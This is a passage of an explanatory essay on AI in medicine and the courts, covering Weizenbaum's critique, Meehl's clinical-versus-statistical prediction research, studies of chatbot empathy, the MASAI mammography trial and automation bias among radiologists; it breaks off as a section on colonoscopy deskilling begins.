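# AI in medicine and the courts: human judgement and accountability for decisions

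## The claim that AI depersonalises medicine and justice

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in caring for the sick and judging the accused, work that people have long expected other people to do. Hospitals use software to read cancer scans and draft replies to patients' messages, and health insurers use it to sort requests for treatment. Some courts consult a risk score, a number or band showing how likely a person is to reoffend, estimated from data on past offenders. A few judges have begun to write rulings with the help of language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and produce text in reply to a request.

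Critics say that these uses of AI depersonalise medicine and justice. A decision or course of care is depersonalised when no human attends to the person as an individual. Critics also say that courts will find it harder to establish any human being's criminal responsibility. Criminal responsibility means liability to conviction and punishment, and normally requires a guilty act and a culpable state of mind.

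The complaint sounds like a single claim, but it contains at least four, and each needs its own evidence.

- The patient or defendant loses a human relationship. Nobody listens, explains or keeps company.
- The decision loses individual judgement. The result follows from features that the person shares with thousands of others, and nobody asks whether this case is different.
- Nobody answers for the result. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and critics expect it to vanish somewhere between the doctor, the hospital and the software company.
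- Human judges lose the power to assign guilt.

These losses can occur separately. A parole board that follows a statistical table without meeting the prisoner gives up the relationship and most of the judgement, but its members are still accountable for their decisions. A physician who sits kindly at a bedside but reads out a treatment plan she has never examined keeps the relationship without exercising judgement.

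The claim about guilt also has two meanings, which critics often confuse. The first is that a machine replaces the judge and delivers the verdict. The second is that a machine contributes to the harm itself, for instance by giving advice that kills a patient, and the court then finds no human who fairly meets the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Banning machine judges would prevent the first problem but would not narrow the responsibility gap.

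### Advice, drafts and decisions

How far the complaint holds depends on what the machine does. It may advise, giving a score, a flag or a suggestion to a person who makes the decision. It may draft the text of the decision, such as a judgment or a letter to a patient, which a person then edits and signs. Or it may decide, in which case its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

Drafting a court's judgment is more than a mild form of advice, because the court owes the parties a written statement of reasons that allows them to understand the decision and appeal against it. If software wrote those reasons, a reader of the judgment cannot tell whether the judge reasoned that way or merely found the reasoning acceptable afterwards.

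The standard safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each machine output before it takes effect. This is meant to limit the machine to advising or drafting, but whether it does depends on the quality of the approval. Nominal review is human approval given without real examination of the case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

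The two failures call for different remedies. A doctor who signs forty forms in an hour has not looked at the cases, and more time might fix that. A doctor with automation bias may have studied the scan for ten minutes and still accepted the software's reading over her own. Nominal review also creates a problem for accountability, because the person who signs can be blamed for a decision to which they contributed almost nothing.

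### Where the worry comes from

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the classic version of this complaint in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book's subject as the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. According to the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which is computation and can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgement and involves emotion and other factors that calculation leaves out. On this view, computers should not make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

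In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered point by point a hostile review by McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford. Their sharpest exchange was about psychotherapy. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no good objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one has to ask what the patient loses. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that a culture that accepted it would develop a poorer idea of what a human being is.

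That objection does not depend on how intelligent machines are. Weizenbaum, quoting his own book, said he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. But he thought this intelligence would remain alien to certain human affairs, because a computer would learn from a different kind of life. Fifty years of progress in AI have therefore barely affected his argument, which is hard to test for the same reason. He presented the harm to patients' self-image as a belief and a fear, and his reply contains no evidence that people who confide in a machine come to see themselves as things. Researchers could investigate this by asking patients.

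His best illustration also complicates the contrast between humans and machines. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend so many years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew that they end up seeing everyone that way, themselves included. A surgeon needs psychological distance while operating, but should keep some awareness of the patient as a whole person. If that is right, humans depersonalise medicine even without computers. A fair test has to compare the machine with the doctors and judges people actually get, including the tired and indifferent ones. The reply discusses therapists and surgeons but not judges, though the principle would carry over easily enough, since a professional also has to classify a defendant, who may come to see himself as the classification.

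The most prominent recent version of this worry comes from the Catholic Church. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) dated 15 May 2026, Leo XIV (2026) warns that important decisions about people may pass entirely to automated systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness, and above all, the hope that people are able to change" (paragraph 102). The paragraph lists employment, credit, public services and reputation. It does not mention hospitals or criminal courts, so applying the warning to them goes beyond the text. The warning extends most easily to sentencing and parole, because a court there has to predict the conduct of someone who has already done wrong, and the hope that the person can change is directly at issue.

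In the paragraphs that follow, Pope Leo XIV emphasises responsibility more than warmth. Empathy, he remarks, can be simulated. The graver loss comes when an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility for the judgement, because the exclusion then looks neutral and its victims find it hard to object. He asks for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a specific decision. He describes accountability as being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it, challenge it when necessary and repair the harm. He says the opacity of current systems is an obstacle to this, because people cannot easily correct an error or assign responsibility for it when they cannot trace how the system produced the result.

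He also denies that such systems are morally neutral tools. Somebody has chosen in advance what a system measures, what it ignores and how it classifies people. The human in the loop who reviews the output at the end of the process can refuse a single result but has no say in the categories used to produce it.

The two critics want different things. Weizenbaum thought that some tasks should stay closed to computers however well the machines performed them. The passages on responsibility in *Magnifica Humanitas* object to full delegation and to systems that exclude people without appeal. They allow machine advice if an identifiable person answers for its use, and Leo XIV says explicitly that technology can support people in caring for one another. A hospital could therefore satisfy much of the encyclical with good procedures, whereas Weizenbaum would have objected to the machine therapist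 whatever procedures were in place.

### The case for the formula

The opposing case is older than both and rests on counts of right and wrong predictions. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by experts who thought over the facts about a person with predictions made by a formula that combined those facts. ("Clinical" in this literature means any informal expert judgement, whether at a bedside or on a parole board.) According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl had 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

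The earliest of these comparisons concerned parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recount how the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons for a report of 1928. He took 21 facts about each, such as the crime, the sentence and the prisoner's age, and simply counted how many favoured success and how many did not. Prison psychiatrists gave their own forecasts. Meehl's book has the results for two of them:

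| Forecast | First psychiatrist correct | Second psychiatrist correct | Burgess's count correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole will succeed | 85% | 80% | 76% |
| Parole will fail | 30% | 51% | 69% |

The psychiatrists could also put difficult cases aside as doubtful, while the count had to cover everyone.

The second row should trouble defenders of individual judgement. When the first psychiatrist expected a prisoner to fail, he was wrong seven times in ten. A board that trusted him would have kept many people in prison who would have done well outside, and would have justified this as expert attention to the individual. But the count also has a problem. Pollock's extracts show that its 21 facts included the nationality of the prisoner's father and the size of the prisoner's community, neither of which a prisoner can change by good conduct. The decision to count such facts is the sort of built-in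 choice that Leo XIV has in mind when he denies that tools are neutral.

The medical evidence in the early studies was psychiatric. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman tested a 30-item scale that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90 per cent and the psychiatric staff for 52 per cent; among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Grove and Meehl point out that many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. This bears on the charge of depersonalisation, because doctors had still looked at each patient and formed a view. The formula took over only the last step, combining thirty observations into one forecast. People do that step badly because they weight the facts poorly and apply even those weights inconsistently.

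William Grove and four colleagues pooled the studies comparing experts with formulas in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000 and summarised by Grove and Meehl in 1996. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from diagnosis and treatment outcomes to parole violation and business failure. They counted one method as better only when the gap was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the expert did better in 8. Those eight had no subject or profession in common. In most of the studies the expert had more information than the formula, and neither long experience nor more years of training made much difference.

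The result is solid, but people who cite it tend to overstate it. Nearly half of the studies were ties. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review of the debate, reports a small but consistent advantage for statistical methods across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, with an effect size of 0.12. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should favour the formula because formulas usually cost less. That is fair if only accuracy and money matter, but a patient who values a doctor's attention could prefer the doctor when the two are equally accurate.

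Pollock's extracts also show that Meehl was more cautious than his reputation suggests. In all but one of his studies, the outcome was success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis, so the 1954 book offers little evidence about general medicine. He complained that researchers had described some of the experts too poorly for anyone to judge their skill, and had tested some formulas on the same group they used to set the weights. The later pool of studies partly addressed the gap in medical coverage by including many more medical questions. In cancer care, for example, doctors' intuitive estimates of how long palliative patients will live are mostly inaccurate and too optimistic, according to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*.

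A more basic limit is that each of these studies needed a later outcome to show who had been right, such as whether a parolee reoffended or a patient recovered. A verdict of guilt concerns a past act, and usually no later event shows whether the judge was right. The evidence therefore covers prognosis, sentencing forecasts and parole, but not verdicts, which many legal thinkers regard as human acts of blame in any case. It also does not address accountability, because accuracy rates do not determine whom an injured patient can sue.

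Defenders of human judgement reply that a doctor or judge should overrule a formula whenever a case has something special about it. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then someone learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Any sensible person would overrule the formula.

Grove and Meehl answer by looking at the cases where expert and formula disagree. In a forecast with two possible outcomes, the two are right equally often when they agree, so only the disagreements affect which does better. If the expert overrules the formula in a share *q* of all cases and is right in a share *r* of those, the expert's overall hit rate exceeds the formula's by *q*(2*r* − 1), which is positive only when *r* is above one half. An expert who overrules one case in ten and is right in 40 per cent of them ends up two percentage points worse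 than the formula. Since experts in the studies generally did no better overall, their overrulings cannot have been right more often than wrong. Unlike a broken leg, the special circumstances that impress a parole board are seldom plain facts and seldom have a certain consequence.

The paper concedes that this does not settle the matter. Many disagreements with the formula arise because the expert weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, and these could hide a smaller number of deliberate overrulings that do improve decisions. No study known at the time of writing had separated the two. The paper provisionally advises letting experts overrule the formula, but only when a high threshold is met.

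Keeping a human in the loop may not improve decisions. A reviewer who never overrules the machine may be reviewing in name only, and one who overrules it freely may be making the decisions worse. One of Meehl's studies, in which fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students, gives a hint of how people and formulas work together. According to Pollock's notes, weak predictors who used the statistical table rose to the level of the good ones, but counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula alone, a result of borderline statistical significance. The study covered only student grades and simple equations, so it can't settle whether human review works elsewhere, but it is a reason to test that review in each setting.

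Grove and Meehl reject the charge of dehumanisation. They argue that a doctor who chooses penicillin for a sore throat because trials favour it does not have to be cold with the patient, since choosing the treatment and dealing with the person are separate parts of the work. They also argue that the moral charge applies to a practitioner who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer. Citing Thomas Aquinas, they say that to care for someone is to will that person's good, and that such a practitioner is using the patient for the sake of his own feelings.

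This is a strong reply to the objection that individual judgement is lost, at least where the formula really is more accurate. It answers the objection that a relationship is lost only if a human being still does the talking, a condition nobody in 1996 had much reason to spell out. A formula that predicts relapse leaves the conversation to the doctor, whereas a language model that writes the doctor's answer to a frightened patient takes over part of it.

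## Patients' messages answered by chatbots and by doctors

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues gave it 195 questions that people had posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where medical volunteers answer strangers. Each question already had an answer from a doctor whose credentials the moderators had verified. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), the researchers removed phrases that would reveal which answer was the chatbot's, shuffled each pair of answers and showed it to three health professionals. The raters chose the better answer and scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "empathy or bedside manner".

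The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6 per cent of the 585 evaluations. Its answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the doctors' averaged 2.15. Based on the raters' average scores, 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's answers were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. All three raters preferred the chatbot's answer to a person who had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor replied that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave a poison control number. The chatbot wrote that it was sorry, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, described when to seek help and added that blindness was unlikely.

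This result is limited by its use of forum posts, where volunteer doctors wrote to people they had never met, without access to their medical records. The comparison leaves out the relationship that critics expect a machine to damage. The doctors' answers were also shorter, averaging 52 words against the chatbot's 211, and raters may have mistaken length for warmth. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62 per cent.

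The study's other weakness is that all five raters were its coauthors, and none of them had asked any of the questions. When they scored the bedside manner of a written answer, they were guessing how it would strike somebody else. They may not have been blind to the source either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators recognised between 98.6 and 100 per cent of the chatbot's answers. However, the mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) guessed authorship at about chance level.

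### What later comparisons found

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, gathered 15 comparisons of this kind. Chatbots scored higher on empathy in 13 of them, and both exceptions concerned dermatology. The researchers could pool 13 studies, and found a standardised mean difference (the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. At 0.87, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would seem more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time.

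The gap varied widely between studies, from 2.08 in the chatbot's favour for replies to patients' complaints to 0.99 in the doctors' favour for one set of dermatology questions. Professionals replied to their own patients with the records in front of them in only two of the 15 studies. The chatbot led by a modest 0.48 in one, and the dermatologists scored higher in the other. The only study that used a validated empathy questionnaire, to rate answers to four common patient emails, found the smallest chatbot lead, 0.15. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, the chatbot's brief answers did not score significantly higher than the human ones. These studies are few and small, but they suggest that the chatbot's advantage shrinks as the comparison gets closer to ordinary care.

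All the raters in the 15 studies were observers, although some were patients standing in for the person who had asked. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text conversations with AI are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy, which is more than the evidence supports, because nobody asked the people receiving the answers. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies and found a slightly larger difference, 1.02, but their review uses some of the same research, including the Reddit study. They found no study that directly assessed long-term trust.

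Nearly all of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still compared them with forum posts, in this case Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. The physicians' replies again drew more negative ratings for empathy than the models' did.

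### Trials with patients

An observer and a patient can judge the same consultation differently. *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (2025) compared the two in simulated emergency consultations. In the main grading, ChatGPT scored 4.50 for empathy and the physicians scored 1.75. The simulated patient, surveyed straight after each session, rated ChatGPT only slightly higher than the physicians. The difference was statistically significant on only one question, which asked how far the consultation had eased the patient's worries.

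In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients of a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and never had to stop one. Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they would have preferred a nurse's questions. The researchers also excluded mental health complaints, where a cold answer might do the most harm, and the patients were paid volunteers.

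The chatbot's transcript and summary went to the doctor who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read either before the appointment.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, report a larger, randomised trial in western China that analysed 2,069 patients and care partners at two hospitals. Two groups spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, one of them with staff support, and the specialist then received a report. In the third group the specialist knew only the patient's age and sex. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Yet the chatbot users rated their doctor higher for attentiveness (3.87 against 3.36 out of 5) and interpersonal regard (4.02 against 3.43).

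This trial is the best evidence so far that a machine can take over part of the conversation without making the rest feel colder. The patients were rating the doctor, who may have spent less of a very short visit collecting basic facts. They also knew which group they were in, which may have raised their scores, and high-income participants reported no significant difference in attentiveness. Specialists in the trial saw about 15 per cent more patients per shift than comparable colleagues outside it, so the hospital used at least some of the saved time to see more people. The results might differ where visits already last half an hour.

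In both trials a doctor saw the patient afterwards, unlike in Utah's trial of prescriptions renewed by AI. Doctors also stay involved when hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, almost always edited the ones they did use before sending them, and did not consistently save time. The editing is some evidence that review was more than a formality, at least among the clinicians who chose to use the drafts.

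### The same words under another name

Most of the comparisons hid the author, whereas a patient will often know or suspect who wrote a message. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested what that knowledge does. In two experiments with 2,280 people in total, everyone read the same answers to questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux. Some readers learned that a doctor had written them, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together. (The last was true throughout, since a physician had edited text from ChatGPT.)

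Readers found the advice less empathic and less reliable under the AI label, and said they were less willing to follow it. The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for empathy in the first experiment. Readers scored advice labelled "human + AI" no better than advice labelled as AI alone. Under every label, they found the text equally easy to understand and were about as likely to save a link to the supposed service.

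To find out whether the label matters more than the text, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, went back to 65 of the Reddit exchanges. Each of 1,454 people in the United States read one question and one answer while imagining that they were the patient. The researchers varied both the real author and the author they named. The average empathy scores, out of 5, were:

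| Real author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing who actually wrote the answer moved the score by about a full point, while changing who readers were told wrote it moved the score by about a third of a point or less. When both answers were correctly labelled, readers still rated the chatbot's above the doctor's. Disclosure therefore lowers the chatbot's score but does not remove its lead, at least for short forum replies. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) similarly found that readers gave more credit to advice from a nurse than from an AI, but that it mattered more whether the advice matched their intuitions.

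Howcroft and colleagues cite a less favourable result from online emotional-support chats, where replies written with AI lost their advantage once users learned that AI had been used. Ruben's readers were imagining a stranger's worry, and people may care more about where a comforting message comes from when it is meant for them, but one experiment of each kind is not enough to settle that.

People also think less of doctors who use AI for other work. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults judged a doctor less empathic, competent and trustworthy if the description mentioned AI, even for administrative tasks. Clinics therefore have a reason not to tell patients when they use AI, which would make it harder for patients to know whom to hold accountable for what they read.

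### The fear of being treated as average

One explanation for this resistance, proposed before ChatGPT, is "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine is less able than a human provider to take account of a person's unique characteristics and circumstances. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use automated health care than human care and would pay less for it, and traced their reluctance to this worry.

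People who considered themselves more unique resisted care from AI more strongly. Longoni and colleagues report that the resistance disappeared when they presented the care as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human's decision. Replying to critics in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) added that this resistance is one consideration among others, such as cost and performance, and that people do not always refuse care from AI.

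The finding about support for a human decision seems to conflict with that of Reis and colleagues, whose readers gave no credit for a doctor's involvement. The wording may explain the difference. In their second experiment, the combined label described a chatbot's answer that a doctor had revised. Patients may be more willing to accept a doctor consulting a machine than one correcting its answer.

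The finding of uniqueness neglect concerns what patients expect, and they can be wrong. Ruben and colleagues asked trained assistants to score the Reddit answers for signs of personalised, active listening, without knowing who had written them. On a three-point scale, the chatbot averaged 2.41 and the physicians 1.56.

### Whether simulated care is care

Philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether a patient has received care if she feels understood by a message that no person wrote. One view is that she has not, because care requires someone who attends to her. She can feel understood and be mistaken, just as a person can feel loved and be mistaken. Someone who attends to her may also remember her the next week and worry when she stops writing. The Topol Review, a 2019 report commissioned by the UK government, held that AI cannot replicate empathy and compassion, and Leo XIV also treats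 care as something people give one another.

On the other view, the patient's experience is enough for a reply to count as empathetic. Medicine values empathy largely for its effects, such as less pain and anxiety, and people judge a consultation to be kind without checking what the doctor felt. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. It argues that an AI system could plausibly meet this definition, and that objecting that AI cannot feel holds it to a stricter standard than doctors.

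That argument has two weaknesses. First, the definition still requires understanding, and the two sides disagree about whether a language model understands anyone's feelings. Second, it is a professional definition. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which laypeople were more likely to define empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, which a single message can hardly provide.

In their table, readers gave the highest score to a chatbot's text under a physician's name, so if experience were all that mattered, a clinic would do best to deceive its patients. Defenders of the experience view can answer that an openly labelled chatbot still outscored the doctors, and that deception spoils the experience once patients discover it. Those who insist on attention also face a difficulty, because by their standard a doctor who dashes off two lines has not cared for the patient either. The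 assistants found the doctors' replies far more rushed than the chatbot's, 2.42 against 1.11 on the three-point scale.

The studies can measure only the patient's experience, and most of them measured an onlooker's estimate of it. An empathy score cannot establish that anyone was paying attention to the patient. Researchers can look for signs of attention in the text, but a chatbot can produce those too, and the scores for listening suggest that it often does so better than a hurried doctor.

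Patients can still learn something about an answer from such traces. One of the Reddit questions came from a 28-year-old who had read that people with an untreated narrowing of the aorta live to 35 on average. The chatbot expressed sympathy, described the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional about the anxiety, but did not mention the figure. The doctor explained that the figure was an average for people who never get treatment, and that this patient seemed to have none of the complications that kill them.

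## Doctors checking a machine in cancer screening

A woman who goes for breast screening seldom meets the radiologists who read her mammogram, so a machine can do little harm to the relationship between them. She needs somebody to look properly at her images. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, because a second reader catches cancers that the first overlooks. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to maintain this because they lack experienced breast radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and no sign of cancer in most of them.

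Screening is also a good place to test human oversight of AI. Many missed cancers are found later, so researchers can count mistakes, which is rarely possible for verdicts of guilt. They can measure how much a doctor's check adds to the machine's reading, and whether doctors who use the machine every day remain able to check it.

### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial within Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard procedure, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer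 screening* describes it, the software sorted the mammograms and then supported the radiologists who read them:

1. A program called Transpara analysed the images and estimated the risk that they showed cancer.
2. Examinations with a low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist, and those with a high risk went to two.
3. The radiologists had the software's analysis to help them as they read.
4. The final decision stayed with the radiologists.

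The software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, though it only advised them on whether the woman had cancer. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single radiologist. That is roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a cut of 45 per cent, close to the 44.2 per cent fall in workload that the trial reported.

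*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the trial's results for cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the later count of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers in these two groups that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

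| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher than under standard reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the interval also includes an 18 per cent rise.

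AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden at least until then. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

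MASAI shows that radiologists working with this software can replace much of the double reading. It cannot show how much the radiologists added, because no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that applied different ways of reading to the same examinations, allows a rough estimate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists in that trial, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. On those figures, the radiologist added about six cancers for every hundred found by two radiologists. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true contribution could be smaller or larger.

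### When the machine and the doctor both miss

A second reading is valuable when it catches what the first one missed. For a machine and a doctor, the chance that a cancer escapes both is:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the machine missed)

The last term is easy to get wrong. In an invented example, 1,000 women have cancer, the machine misses 100 of them, and a doctor reading alone misses 200. If their errors were unrelated, the doctor would miss a fifth of the machine's 100, and only 20 cancers would escape both. But a tumour too faint for software to detect is often hard for people to see as well, so the example assumes that a doctor who reads independently misses 40 of those 100.

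Now suppose that the doctor sees the machine's answer first and accepts some share *d* of its all-clears without really examining the images. She misses every cancer in that share and 40 per cent of the cancers in the rest, so her chance of missing a cancer that the machine missed is *d* + 0.4(1 − *d*). In this invented example, the results are:

| All-clears accepted unexamined | Doctor's chance of missing what the machine missed | Cancers that escape both | Cancers her check rescues |
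|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 25% | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| 50% | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| 75% | 85% | 85 | 15 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The machine is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, the doctor's review is nominal and has no effect on the number of missed cancers. A better machine might not make up for a nominal review. If new software missed only 50 cancers but the doctor trusted it completely, all 50 would go undetected, compared with 40 under the older software and an independent doctor. The formula also leaves out cancers that the machine flags and the doctor dismisses.

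An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews provided figures for the last term. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Their chance of missing such a cancer rose from 29 to 61 per cent, about what the formula would give if they had accepted 45 per cent of the AI's all-clears without checking them. The experiment was small, and its designers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

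*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that, in a test set with many more cancers than normal, AI support cut the average time for double-reading an examination from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7 per cent and specificity rose by 28 per cent.

These experiments are consistent with MASAI. Deferring to software can make readers miss some cancers, while its prompts help them find others, and in the Swedish programme the additional detections evidently outnumbered the additional misses. The balance depends on how often the software misses a cancer, however, and a hospital that monitors only its total detection rate would not notice that its doctors had stopped catching those misses.

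### Wrong advice and experienced readers

Software can also mislead a reader by giving a definite wrong answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that runs from benign to malignant. The readers saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports how often each group rated the mammogram correctly:

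| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, and were less confident in their own ratings.

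The experiment shows that expert readers are susceptible to automation bias, but it is weak evidence of how often that bias harms patients. Three in ten suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would produce, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares the radiologists' performance after wrong advice with their performance after right advice. Right advice presumably helped them, so the drop overstates how much worse they did than they would have done with no advice.

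Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment on brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 19 out of 30 to 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience may have helped more here because the AI marked a spot on the scan, which an expert could inspect and reject, whereas Dratsch's readers had to judge a category for the whole mammogram. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were 30 readings per group.

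Doctors can be swayed by human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Double reading by two people would therefore lose some of its value if the second radiologist knew the first one's answer. The German programme requires two independent readers, and the same reasoning supports withholding the machine's answer until the doctor has reached her own.

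### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

Independent reading works only while doctors can still find disease unaided. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lose that ability after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, and AI can mark possible polyps on the live image. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may turn into cancer).

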